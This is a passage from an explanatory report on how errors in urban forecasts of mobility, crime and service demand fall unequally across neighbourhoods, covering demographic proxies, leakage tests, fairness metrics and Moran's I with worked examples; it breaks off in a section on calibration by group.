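# Unequal error in urban forecasting: how neighbourhood and demographic proxies enter predictions of mobility, crime and service demand

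## What urban forecasts do and whom their errors affect

Urban forecasting uses past records to predict how many trips, crimes or service requests will occur in each part of a city over the next hour, day or month. Police forces, city departments and transport companies use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols, repair crews and vehicles. To make a forecast, they divide the city into districts. In this report, a district is any area with its own prediction, such as a census tract, a grid square or a police beat. Every forecast contains errors, and these are rarely spread evenly across districts. Where people live apart by race and income, errors that vary by district tend to vary by race and income too.

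*FairDRL-ST* (2025), a paper on forecasting mobility demand, lists users of public transport, emergency services and traffic management among the people such models can affect. Most of them will never see the forecast. Someone who waits twenty minutes for a car, or passes a patrol on the same corner every evening, has little way of knowing that a forecast contributed to the wait or the patrol's location.

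### From record to action

West Midlands Police, in England, has used a forecast of knife crime by people under 25 since April 2024. The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* (2024), an entry in the professional body's collection of police practices, describes the process. Analysts take the numbers and locations of past knife crimes, and of crime more generally, from offences logged in the force's crime-recording system and feed them to a statistical model. The model predicts where knife crime is most likely over a four-week period and how many offences to expect in total. Only Project Guardian, the force's serious youth violence team, can access the dashboard that shows these forecasts next to past crimes. The team weighs the forecasts against intelligence reports and writes deployment plans for each local policing unit, and constables carry out the patrols.

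The force reports that the model is, on average, 38% more accurate than a traditional hotspot approach. It also counts the cost of patrolling false positives, which are places where the model predicted crime that did not occur. That figure covers officers' time but not the burden on residents whom officers stop on wrongly flagged streets, and an average over the whole force area cannot show which neighbourhoods bear that burden most often. The College lists the practice as untested.

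Ride-hailing companies follow the same steps, but faster. Smyl and Bell (2018), in *Forecasting at Uber*, described predicting rider demand and driver supply in fine detail by place and time, so that the company could direct drivers to areas before they became busy. The platform in *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning* (2026) sends some of its idle cars to regions with high forecast demand at each decision stage and keeps the rest available for passengers. If the forecast is wrong, the company pays for empty driving, and the region the cars left has fewer cars.

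In Dubai, the time between recording an incident and acting on it has shrunk to minutes. Ali (2026) reported in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* that the police showed a mapping platform in November 2026 that displays emergency reports as they arrive and recommends positions and routes for patrol cars. Officers also use the platform to find places with repeated fights or thefts and to plan extra patrols there.

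Before modelling the logged events, someone has to choose the size of the district and the length of the time slot, a step that gets little attention. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction*, counted Chicago trips by the hour in squares one kilometre wide. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025) uses squares three kilometres wide and predicts the next day's count for each type of crime. One of the early American police tools used 500-foot squares, according to the National Academies' workshop record, *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Large districts combine unlike neighbourhoods into one number, while small ones often hold so few events that a single report can raise a square's ranking.

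### How a spatio-temporal model works

A spatio-temporal model predicts a value for each district at a future time from past values there and in related districts, usually with some outside information added. A stripped-down version fits on one line:

forecast = *a* × (the district's own recent count) + *b* × (weighted average of recent counts in related districts) + *c* (an adjustment for weather, hour or holiday)

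Suppose a district had 10 trips in the last hour and its neighbours averaged 20. If *a*, the weight on the district's own count, is 0.6, *b*, the weight on its neighbours' average, is 0.3, and the adjustment for a rainy Friday evening is 2, the forecast is 6 + 6 + 2, or 14 trips. Developers run the model on past data and adjust the weights to minimise the total gap between predicted and recorded counts across all districts. Modern systems replace this formula with a neural network of many layers but use much the same inputs.

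Forecasts for a district rely heavily on its own past data. For an hourly series with a weekly pattern, Smyl and Bell's baseline is the value at the same hour one week earlier, and they recommend judging more elaborate methods against it. Zheng and colleagues' models predicted the next hour's trips from those of the previous six hours, along with rainfall, time of day, day of the week and holidays.

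A forecasting model can use data from related districts in one of two ways. If the city is divided into a grid, the model slides a small window across the map and combines data from each square with data from the squares around it. In a standard network, the weights in that window are the same everywhere in the city. The model can instead represent the city as a graph, where each district is a point connected to others by lines. In the Chicago study in *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), lines between closer districts carry more weight.

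Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal (2026), in *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer*, describe a system of this kind used in Uber's app. Every five minutes it predicts how long a car will take to cross each of roughly 100 million road segments, up to three hours ahead. Its inputs cover the segment, nearby roads and the wider region, each over the last hour, past days and weeks, and the long term, along with holidays and events. The model can rely on fresh measurements from the segment where traffic is dense, and can give more weight to the neighbourhood and region where there are few Uber trips.

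This borrowing is sensible, because a quiet road would hardly have a forecast without it. But the prediction for a place with few records then largely reflects the places around it. If the place differs from its surroundings, the forecast will be inaccurate, and developers will have little data to help them notice. Uber uses the forecasts to help determine routes, prices and arrival times.

### The residual and its sign

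The residual is the recorded value minus the predicted value. If 20 people ordered a car in a district and the model predicted 15, the residual is +5. The residual is positive when the model under-predicts and negative when it over-predicts.

Zheng and colleagues interpret a positive percentage error as the share of people wanting a ride who would go without one if the company sent exactly as many cars as forecast. The residual of 5 is 25% of the 20 recorded trips, so one in four would have gone without. In majority-Black parts of Chicago, they found that the average percentage error was positive at all times of day, both with a standard neural network and with their own improved one. Zhuang and colleagues found a matching pattern with another widely used model, which over-predicted trips in the centre and under-predicted them in the south, where many of Chicago's minority residents live.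 They expect over-predicted areas to receive more mobility resources and under-predicted areas fewer. Similarly, a repair department that expects too few broken street lights in a district will schedule too few crews for it.

A measure that ignores the sign of an error counts a surplus of five cars the same as a shortage of five. It also doesn't show whether errors persist in one direction. Small errors in the same direction add up over a month, whereas errors that alternate in sign largely cancel. Cirit and colleagues had this problem with travel-time predictions, which drifted too high or too low after each weekly retraining, by an amount that varied with the city and the time of day. Small errors on single segments grew into much larger ones over a whole trip. Uber now applies a running correction, computed separately for each city. This can bring a city's average residual to zero and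 still leave one neighbourhood under-predicted and another over-predicted by the same amount.

Errors in crime forecasts can do harm in both directions. Over-prediction can bring unwarranted patrols. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who gave the opening presentation in the National Academies workshop's session on place-based forecasts, listed the concerns that early tools had raised: that data was used to justify over-policing disenfranchised areas, that money went to surveillance rather than support, and that a "high-crime" label would justify more stops. Under-prediction means too little protection. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the same workshop that more than half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home, and that over 90% of the victims were not white. He saw this as an opportunity for police to address violence in communities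 that they had historically served badly.

Ferguson's and Ratcliffe's concerns can both apply to the same street, whose residents may be stopped too often and get too little help after a shooting. Ratcliffe insisted that the police response matters even more than the prediction. A residual shows where a crime forecast missed and in which direction, but judging the harm also requires knowing what officers do when they arrive.

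### Records, models and decision rules

A district can fare worse because the records miss more of what happens there, because the model fits it less well, or because the decision rule turns a small difference into a large one. It helps to distinguish these causes because improving the model does not make up for complaints that nobody filed.

The records used in forecasts contain only what someone logged, which is less than everything that happened (the true incidence). The share that gets recorded, called the reporting rate, varies from place to place. Ferguson pointed out that a crime forecast changes with the kind of data behind it (calls for service, arrests or all reported crimes), because some groups report more readily than others and because arrests depend on police decisions. Usage records also miss suppressed demand, which is need that leaves no trace because the service was absent,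 unaffordable or poor. Zhao and Luo (2026), in *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, give the example of bike-sharing in Manhattan, where the richest fifth of neighbourhoods has 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth has 6.3. Low ridership in the poorer areas may therefore reflect limited access more than low need.

The residual measures the difference between the forecast and the record, so it does not show errors in the record itself. A model that reproduces a faulty record exactly has a residual of zero in every district.

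A model can fit some places better than others even when the records are complete. Training reduces the total error, so the places that supply the most data, or the most regular data, have more influence on the model's weights. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *FairSTG* that road sensors cluster in city centres and that regular areas dominate training. On a standard set of Los Angeles traffic data, one strong model had an average absolute error of 3.49 with a variance of 47.68. The standard deviation was therefore about 6.9, roughly twice the average error, which is a very wide spread. However, this spread reflects differences between times as well as places. On a second dataset, from the San Francisco Bay Area, the sensors with the poorest forecasts were near transport hubs. This kind of uneven fit need not be related to race or income.

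In Chicago, switching to a neural network made forecasts more accurate overall but less accurate in majority-Black areas. Zheng and colleagues compared a standard neural network with ARIMA, an older statistical method that extrapolates from each grid square's past data. The network reduced the average error across the city from 7.16 trips an hour to 6.36. In squares without a Black majority, the error fell from 11.31 to 9.61, but in majority-Black squares it rose by a third, from 1.36 to 1.81. All five neural networks in the comparison did worse in majority-Black squares than all three simpler methods. A company that checked only the citywide average would have switched to the network and overlooked the increase in error in those squares.

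The decision rule is easier to overlook, because it is often not part of the software. Suppose ten potholes open every week in each of two districts. Residents report six in the first district and five in the second, and a model predicts those numbers of reports exactly. If the city divides crew hours in proportion to the forecast, the first district gets 55% and the second gets 45%. If the city has one crew and sends it to the district with the higher forecast, the first district gets all the crew hours every week because of one extra report, even though the model is the same.

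Rankings with a cut-off are common. Planners who choose sites for new bike stations by predicted demand build only at the top of the list, and an officer's risk map marks some 500-foot squares and omits the rest. Other rules reduce the effect of forecast errors. A ride-hailing platform that holds back part of its idle fleet, for example, can still serve some of the passengers whom the forecast missed. Zhuang and colleagues trace disparity in predictions to data collection and to the models that propagate its biases. That is reasonable for a study of models, but anyone judging a city service also has to look at the rule that turns predictions into decisions.

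### Findings about places and findings about persons

Most research on unequal error has no data on the individual rider, caller or victim. It groups districts by census make-up and compares the groups. Zheng and colleagues called a square Black if more than half of its residents were, giving 73 such squares and 102 others. Zhao and Luo divided stations by whether the median household income of the surrounding census tract reached the city's median. Zhuang and colleagues related the residual in each of 77 large Chicago zones to the racial make-up of its population.

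Chicago suits the method unusually well because few squares sit near the dividing line. In Zheng and colleagues' study area, the Black share of the population is below 13% in most of the northern part and above 88% in most of the southern part. In a more mixed city, squares at 49% and 51% would fall into opposite groups even though they hardly differ.

Even in Chicago, the result is about places. It supports the claim that the models under-predicted trips from majority-Black squares, but not an estimate of how many Black riders went without a car. The counts cover every trip that starts in a square, including those by visitors and people on their way home from work. A Black resident of a mostly white square counts towards the other group. If a square is 60% Black and the model misses 20 of its 100 trips, those 20 riders might be mostly Black, mostly white or anything in between. Statisticians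 call drawing conclusions about individuals from a group's average the ecological fallacy.

Zhao and Luo report one fairness gap that they call "individual-based", a label that can mislead because the measure relies on census averages. It treats each station as a mix of income groups in proportion to the residents of its tract. To go beyond these averages, researchers would need the race or income of the people who made the trips or calls. Zhuang and colleagues observe that privacy concerns and regulation often rule out collecting such information or using it in a model.

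## How a model learns race and income without being given them

Leaving race and income out of the data, the simplest precaution against a biased forecast, usually achieves little because other inputs carry the same information. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, from which someone can infer a sensitive attribute such as the racial make-up of a district. Computer scientists use the term redundant encoding when several inputs hold the same fact in different forms, so that deleting one leaves the fact in place. This is very common in city data because the inputs to an urban forecast describe places, and in a segregated city a description of a place reveals much about who lives there.

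### District identifiers and coordinates

In Chicago, even a very rough location reveals a square's likely racial makeup, because the north of Zheng and colleagues' study area is mostly under 13% Black and the south mostly over 88%. Guessing that every square has no Black majority would be right for 102 of the 175 squares, or 58%. Knowing only whether each square was in the north or the south would make the guesses much more accurate.

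A forecasting model that receives a latitude or a row number can learn to distinguish areas that differ in race or income. Replacing the coordinates with arbitrary district codes does not prevent this, because the model can still learn a separate adjustment for each district from its records. In Chicago, that adjustment will often apply to a population drawn almost entirely from one group. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023) point out in *Fair Spatial Indexing* that bias is harder to detect when it enters through location than through a column with a few categories, because the link between location and race or income is harder to pin down.

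Auditors use the same link. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of mobility prediction in Texas, had no demographic data on the people whose movements it analysed. It used the census make-up of each person's home postal area to estimate the probability that they were Hispanic, white, Black or Asian, and compared the model's results across these groups. It used these probabilities only in aggregate.

### Past counts, buildings and flows

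Even if the developers delete the coordinates and the codes as well, the model still has each district's past counts, which any forecaster needs. In Zheng and colleagues' data, ride-hailing demand outside the majority-Black squares peaks twice on average, from 7 to 10 in the morning and from 5 to 8 in the evening. In majority-Black squares it peaks only in the morning. A square with 100 trips at eight in the morning and 95 at six in the evening therefore resembles the squares that are not majority-Black, while a square with 20 and 9 resembles the majority-Black ones. Their models received only the previous six hours of trips, but at eight in the evening those hours include the evening peak. In these data the cue indicates race but not income, because squares with many low-income households, taken together, have both peaks.

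Crime records can also be used to sort a city into types of place. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, divided Mexico City into 1,058 hexagonal cells and described each one using only the timing and type of its recorded crimes, drawn from more than 1.8 million records. They then trained a neural network to match cells with similar profiles. Many of the matched cells were far apart on the map, so the records captured more than location. The researchers did not check whether matched cells had similar incomes. They also warn that a cell's profile reflects reporting habits and policing as well as crime.

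Many forecasts add data on points of interest, such as shops, clinics and restaurants, which can reveal an area's income directly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) predicted the median income of areas in American cities from their businesses and from how users of the review site Yelp interacted with those businesses. The method cannot make predictions for areas without listed businesses, and Yelp's users are not representative of the population.

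Satellite images of buildings and streets give similar clues. *Demographics-Informed Neural Network for Multi-Modal Spatiotemporal forecasting of Urban Growth* (2025) used them to predict the make-up of local populations and reported an overall R² of 0.799. R² is the share of the variation between places that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The figure pools race and ethnicity with population size, age and sex, so it does not show how well the images predict race alone. Accuracy varied between racial and ethnic groups, which the study attributes to the physical traces of past segregation.

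A model can also learn race and income from flows between districts. If residents of two neighbouring areas rarely visit each other's shops and schools, trip data will separate the areas even though they touch. *Beyond Distance* (2025) learned a representation of urban areas from people's movements and tested whether racial difference between areas helped to explain that representation. The racial term was positive and statistically significant in 14 of 21 estimates. In the other seven it was close to zero or slightly negative, so movement does not follow racial lines everywhere. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* that the places a person regularly visits can also act as a proxy.

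### Averaging over similar neighbours

A graph network passes along clues to a district's racial makeup and income, and it can make a faint clue much stronger. It relies on an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for every district, whose entries are the weights of the links between districts. Multiplying the districts' data by this table gives each district a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Zhuang and colleagues note that this sharing makes the representations of adjacent districts alike.

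In a segregated city, averaging an input over neighbouring districts can make it a stronger proxy for race or income. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and an input averages +1 in one group's districts and −1 in the other's, with random local variation that has a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the input and the group is 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. If the input is then averaged over blocks of nine neighbouring districts that all belong to the same group, the group average stays at +1 or −1, while the variance of the random part falls from 9 to 1, provided it is independent between districts. The correlation rises to 1/√(1 + 1), or 0.71, without any new data. If the two groups' districts were randomly mixed, the same averaging would lower the correlation to about 0.1.

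In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed the effect in credit records, where the network links people rather than districts. On one dataset, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions was 29 percentage points with an ordinary neural network and 35 with a common type of graph network. Hiding the sensitive column alone did not remove the gap. Hiding the four columns that correlated most with the sensitive attribute in the original data reduced the graph network's gap to 11 points. Choosing the four columns by their correlation after averaging reduced it to 8, because averaging had changed which columns revealed the group.

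The result depends on the dataset and the type of graph network. On a second dataset, averaging hardly altered the correlations, and hiding columns made little difference. On the first dataset, another type of graph network had a smaller gap than the ordinary network did. Evidence from cities is less direct. Zhuang and colleagues' standard model received only past trips and distances between areas, and it under-predicted trips in the south of Chicago. This is consistent with the graph passing on information about race, but the south also differs from the city centre in its volume of trips, and that alone could produce part of the pattern.

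### District embeddings and the leakage test

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to summarise something, here a district. According to *GeoJEPA* (2025), researchers build embeddings from movement data, points of interest, road networks and images, and use them to predict crime rates, house prices and delivery volumes, among other things. Many teams can reuse an embedding that one team computed, often without knowing what information it contains. The numbers have no labels such as "income", so checking the list of inputs will not reveal a proxy.

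A leakage test can show whether a forecaster's inputs, or the embeddings it has learned, reveal race or income. The auditor matches the inputs or embeddings to census data on each district's race or income, trains a second model to predict race or income from them in some districts, and scores it on the rest. The score should be compared with that of a constant guess, which already achieves 58% accuracy in the part of Chicago that Zheng and colleagues studied. Comparing it with the score of a model that receives only coordinates shows whether an embedding reveals more than a district's location. The auditor should also hold out whole sections of the city, because if the held-out districts are scattered among the training districts, the second model can score well by matching each one to a nearby training district.

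Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, although they were looking for a cheap way to monitor cities, not for leakage. They took embeddings from AlphaEarth, Prithvi and Clay, three models trained on satellite and other Earth-observation data, and averaged them over census block groups in six American metropolitan areas. They trained standard prediction models on 80% of the block groups and tested them on the rest. For the logarithm of median household income, R² was 0.44 with AlphaEarth, 0.31 with Prithvi and 0.21 with Clay. In separate analyses of each metropolitan area, AlphaEarth's R² for income was 0.47 in Chicago, 0.60 in Los Angeles and 0.66 in Seattle.

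AlphaEarth's training centres on physical variables and leaves out social and economic ones, according to *AEF-Econ* (2026). Its embeddings still contain information about income because richer and poorer areas look different from above. *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place* (2026) coloured a map of Washington, DC, by AlphaEarth's embeddings, and neighbourhoods with different populations were visibly distinct, though a visual check is no substitute for a score on held-out districts.

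Gong and colleagues split the block groups at random, so a test area could lie next to a training area with similar houses and incomes, which probably raised their scores. They did not try to predict race, and they tested embeddings that a forecaster could take as inputs, not the inner workings of a forecaster already in use. Even so, an R² of 0.44 is well above zero, and a city that feeds such embeddings into a demand forecast cannot say that the forecast uses no information about income.

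A positive result shows that the information is available to the forecast, but the forecast may not use it. A forecast of broken street lights might receive an embedding that reveals income perfectly and still base its predictions on the age of the lamps. Even a forecast that does use income may not cause harm, since it could use income to correct an error that would otherwise fall on poor districts. To find out whether the forecast relies on the information, an auditor has to change the input and check whether the predictions change. The auditor also has to compare errors and services across districts to find out whether anyone is worse off.

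A negative result has limits too, because a stronger second model might detect what the first one missed. Releasing only partial data does not guarantee safety either. *MAPPING* (2024) argues that when organisations release graph data with the sensitive features masked and some links removed, outsiders can still infer the sensitive attribute from what is left. In its test on synthetic data, simple changes to the features and links made the inference about 10% less accurate but did not prevent it.

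### Neighbourhood names in language models

A large language model can associate a neighbourhood with race before it receives any local data, because its training text describes the place. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Each prompt gave the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both. This design shows how the rating changes with the input, which a leakage test does not.

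In Chicago, six of the seven models gave almost the same rating everywhere when they received only coordinates, with a standard deviation below 0.13 points. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose ratings varied noticeably. When the models received neighbourhood names, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points across all seven. Names lowered the ratings more where a larger share of residents were Black and where police had recorded more violent crime. These two explanations are hard to separate because the Black share and the violent-crime rate have a correlation of 0.75 in Chicago. Only about eight pairs of neighbourhoods had similar crime rates and very different Black shares, too few to show which explanation is right.

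In Los Angeles, where Nguyen and Lin could control for recorded violent crime and income, all seven models still gave lower safety ratings to neighbourhoods with a larger Hispanic population. For two neighbourhoods with equal crime and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini rated the second 1.14 points less safe. The researchers also asked this model about neighbourhoods placed in the wrong city, such as "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", which is actually in Chicago. The ratings hardly changed, so the model was responding to the name more than to the place. Telling it the neighbourhood's actual crime ranking did not remove the effect.

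Recorded crime is an imperfect control because it depends partly on where police patrol, so Nguyen and Lin compared homicide, which police nearly always record, with offences that officers mostly find on patrol. The ratings followed homicide more closely. The names carried real information about violent crime along with the stereotype, so hiding them removed the bias in most of the models but also nearly all of their ability to tell a safer neighbourhood from a more dangerous one. The study concerns safety ratings, not forecasts of future crime, but forecasters face the same difficulty.

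### Race and income as explicit inputs

Some systems have used neighbourhood or demographic data openly. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System forecasts crime in 125-metre squares. *The Politics and Biases of the "Crime Anticipation System" of the Dutch Police* (Oosterloo and van Schie, 2018) examines how the system combined police records with neighbourhood figures from the national statistics office. Those figures included the number of residents on benefits and, until 2017, the number the office classed as having a "non-Western" background. Dropping the second figure removed ethnicity as a named input, but not necessarily the information it carried, since benefit receipt, past crime and location can all stand in for it.

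Durham Constabulary, in England, used home location in its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which estimated whether someone in custody would commit a serious offence within two years. The estimate helped officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, listed the tool's 34 inputs. Most concerned past offending, but one was the first part of the person's home postcode and another was a code from Mosaic, a commercial product that sorts households into consumer segments for marketing. They warned that if police concentrated on high-risk postcodes, more arrests there would feed into later versions of the model, and reported that the force planned to drop one of the two residential inputs. A sharper objection is that two people with the same record could receive different scores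 because of their addresses. HART is evidence about proxies in policing but not about hotspot maps, because it did not forecast crime by district.

A model given accurate demographic figures can still make poor predictions from them. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, gave language models the racial make-up, income, density and transit access of 8,756 census block groups in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The models predicted whether residents' mobility, such as the distance they travelled or the spread of places they visited, fell in the bottom, middle or top third for the metropolitan area. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.333. The best language model averaged 0.435, and the best conventional models, trained on local data, averaged 0.580.

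The researchers then asked the models whether each characteristic raised or lowered the outcome. They examined Google's Gemma-3-27B most closely, over 28 combinations of city and outcome. It associated a larger Black population with lower mobility in all 25 combinations where its answers showed a clear trend. It associated a larger Asian population with higher mobility in 25 combinations, although the recorded data showed the opposite in 27 of the 28. The model seems to have applied the same assumption about each group whatever the city or type of movement. However, these directions come from the model's explanations, which may not match how it reached its predictions.

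Demographic data can still be worth including. Two districts with the same trip counts over the last six hours may have different counts in the seventh. If their residents' working hours or car ownership explain the difference, a model without that information will apply to both a citywide average dominated by the busiest areas. Removing race or income can then leave a disadvantaged area with larger errors, while the model relies on cruder proxies instead.

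Zheng and colleagues' results partly support this argument, because the benefit of social and demographic data depended on how the model used them. When they added the data to a standard neural network as ordinary inputs, the average error rose slightly, from 6.36 trips an hour to 6.42, and the error in majority-Black squares did not fall. Their own network, which uses the data to give more weight to socially similar neighbours, reduced the error in both groups of squares.

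The argument is also stronger for some services than for others. With a more accurate ride forecast, cars go to people who want them. When a crime forecast uses ethnicity to rank a street higher, officers go there partly because of who lives there, and greater accuracy does not answer the objection to that.

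## Measuring whether errors fall unequally on districts

Two auditors can disagree about which part of a city the same forecast serves worse if they measure error differently. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 residents. Members of a disadvantaged group make up 20% of residents in North and 80% in South. On one day, people take 100 ride-hailing trips from North, where the model predicted 90, and 10 trips from South, where it predicted 6. The residuals are +10 and +4, so the model under-predicted demand in both districts.

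### Absolute and percentage error

The mean absolute error of a group of districts is the average size of their residuals, whatever the sign:

mean absolute error = average of the absolute value of (recorded − predicted)

The forecast error is 10 trips in North and 4 in South, so by this measure the forecast is worse in North. A dispatcher deciding how many spare cars to keep nearby needs this figure, because each stranded passenger needs a car, whichever district they are in.

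The mean percentage error divides each residual by the recorded value and keeps the sign:

mean percentage error = average of (recorded − predicted) ÷ recorded

The percentage error is 10% in North and 40% in South, so by this measure the forecast is worse in South. Zheng and colleagues measure the group gap by subtracting the advantaged group's percentage error from the disadvantaged group's, which gives 30 percentage points here. They prefer percentages because absolute errors look negligible in places with little demand. They also link the measure to equalised odds, the requirement that errors should not depend on a person's group once the true outcome is known. Here, that means everyone who wants a ride should have the same chance of being counted in the forecast, but the chance is 90% in North and 60% in South.

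Comparing absolute errors can mislead when demand differs this much. If the model predicted no trips at all in South, its absolute error there would be 10, the same as in North. The gap between the districts would be zero, but a company that followed the forecast would send no cars to South.

Percentage errors work poorly when counts are small. Missing one trip out of two is a 50% error, and with no recorded trips the formula divides by zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore leave out any hour in which a square had no trips. Suppose South has two trips in one hour and none in the next, and the model predicts one trip in each. The forecast total is right, but the measure leaves out the second hour and shows a 50% under-prediction. Dividing the group's total residual by its total recorded trips avoids this problem, but the busiest districts then dominate the result, so an auditor of quiet districts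 should compute both measures.

Averaging absolute percentage errors also favours low forecasts in quiet districts, because a forecast can fall short by at most 100% but can overshoot by any amount. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model trained to minimise this average is likely to underestimate demand there.

### Correlation with a group's population share

Both measures require the auditor to sort districts into groups. A correlation avoids the cut-off by relating each district's residual to the percentage of its residents who belong to the group:

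correlation = covariance of (residual, group's share) ÷ (standard deviation of residuals × standard deviation of shares)

The correlation runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means that under-prediction tends to be greater where the group's share is larger. With only two districts the correlation is always −1 or +1, so only its sign is informative in this example. The correlation with the disadvantaged group's share is −1 when residuals are measured in trips, because the residual is smaller in South, but +1 when they are measured in percentages. An auditor who reports a correlation therefore has to state which residual they used.

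Zhuang and colleagues correlate residuals, measured in trips, separately with the Black and white shares of the population, then combine the two correlations into a "scaled disparity index". When the correlations have opposite signs, the index is the square root of the product of their absolute values, so +0.3 and −0.3 give 0.3. Because the index drops the signs, it does not show which group's areas a model under-predicted. Four standard graph networks scored between 0.20 and 0.34 on Chicago ride-hailing trips.

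A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Residuals of a tenth of a trip can have a correlation of 1 with race, even though hardly anyone would notice errors that small.

### Gaps in predicted demand per resident

Yan and Howe (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility*, proposed two measures that do not use the recorded trips at all. They designed them for FairST, a forecasting model trained to keep both small. The region-based fairness gap compares predicted demand per resident:

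region-based gap = (predicted trips in advantaged districts ÷ their population) − (predicted trips in disadvantaged districts ÷ their population)

For North and South, this is 90 minus 6, or 84 trips per 1,000 residents. A perfect forecast would score worse, at 100 minus 10, or 90. The table compares the original forecast with four others.

| Forecast (North, South) | Absolute error (North, South) | Percentage error (North, South) | Gap per 1,000 residents |
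|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 6 (original) | 10, 4 | 10%, 40% | 84 |
| 100, 10 (perfect) | 0, 0 | 0%, 0% | 90 |
| 90, 9 | 10, 1 | 10%, 10% | 81 |
| 90, 0 | 10, 10 | 10%, 100% | 90 |
| 48, 48 | 52, 38 | 52%, −380% | 0 |

Equal predicted demand and equal error are therefore different goals. The forecast of 48 trips in each district closes the per-resident gap but misses more than half of North's trips. Yan and Howe accept such departures from the record because they assume that differences in demand between groups come from unequal access, advertising, technology and similar causes. A forecast of 48 might be closer to what people in South need than the record is if they take few trips because few drivers go there, but if they simply travel less, the extra cars will stand idle. The measure cannot show which is true. A model can also close the gap without helping anyone in South, by predicting 6 trips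 in both districts.

In Yan and Howe's data, the recorded trips themselves had large gaps. For shared bikes in Seattle the gap by race was 112.6, which is also what a perfect forecast would have scored. A standard neural network with no fairness correction scored better, at 74.5, only because of its errors. The formula uses each district's population as a share of the city's, so these figures are not trips per 1,000 residents. On that scale North and South each count as 0.5, and their gap is 180 − 12, or 168. The same difference per resident produces a higher score in a larger city, so cities can't be compared by their scores.

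The individual-based fairness gap divides each district's predicted trips between the groups in proportion to their share of its residents, rather than labelling the whole district. The advantaged group gets 80% of North's 90 trips and 20% of South's 6, which makes 73.2 trips for 1,000 people. The disadvantaged group gets 22.8 trips for 1,000 people, so the gap is 50.4. A perfect forecast would again score worse, at 54. The calculation assumes that residents of the same district travel equally often whatever their group.

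Recent studies still use both gaps. *FairDRL-ST* reports them alongside the mean absolute error, which can reveal whether a model closes the gap by predicting badly. Zhao and Luo give a different form of the individual-based gap that averages the districts' per-resident rates without weighting them by population, so a business district with many trips and few residents counts as much as a crowded residential one. The two forms agree for North and South only because their populations are equal.

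Planners who build bike stations only in the highest-ranked places may care more about rank than about the average. Yan and Howe therefore also report the rank correlation between demand and a group's share of residents. In Seattle's recorded trips, this correlation was only 0.016 for race, despite the gap of 112.6. The gap probably came from a few very busy squares rather than a citywide pattern.

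### Moran's I and clusters on the map

None of these measures takes account of where the districts lie. Moran's I is a standard statistic for testing whether neighbouring districts have similar residuals:

*I* = (*N* ÷ *W*) × Σ *a*ᵢⱼ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*) ÷ Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²

*N* is the number of districts, *r*ᵢ is the residual in district *i*, and *r̄* is the average residual. The weight *a*ᵢⱼ is larger when districts *i* and *j* are closer together, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. When the residuals of two neighbouring districts are both above or both below the average, the product of their deviations from it is positive and raises *I*. A value near 1 means strong clustering, a value near 0 means no pattern, and a negative value means that high and low residuals tend to alternate.

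Two districts are too few for the test, so suppose the city is a row of four, two like North followed by two like South. The residuals are 10, 10, 4 and 4. Their average is 7, so the deviations from it are 3, 3, −3 and −3. Each of the three links between neighbours has a weight of 1 and counts once in each direction, so *W* is 6. The products of the deviations across the links are 9, −9 and 9, which total 18 when counted in both directions. The squared deviations total 36. *I* is therefore (4 ÷ 6) × (18 ÷ 36), or 0.33. If the two kinds of district alternated, *I* would be −1.

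To judge whether 0.33 could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the residuals among the districts and recompute *I* each time. Two of the six ways to arrange two 10s and two 4s in a row give 0.33, so a score this high would occur by chance one time in three and is not evidence of clustering. The same test is far more sensitive with hundreds of districts.

In Chicago, the percentage errors of Zheng and colleagues' own network had a Moran's I of 0.477. When they trained it to reduce the racial gap, the value fell to 0.284, so the errors were still clustered, but less strongly.

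Moran's I uses no demographic data, so a cluster of errors around a stadium raises it as much as one in a poor neighbourhood. Low clustering does not rule out a racial pattern either. Two of the models that Zhuang and colleagues tested had very different Moran's I values, 0.064 and 0.394, but similar disparity indices, 0.316 and 0.337 respectively. Moran's I also gives only one number for the whole map, so finding where errors cluster requires another tool, such as a scan statistic.

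### Calibration by group

A forecast is calibrated by group if the same predicted value is followed, on average, by the same recorded value in both groups. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, define the gap at a predicted value *z* as:

miscalibration at *z* = average recorded value in group 1 when the forecast is *z* − average recorded value in group 2 when the forecast is *z*

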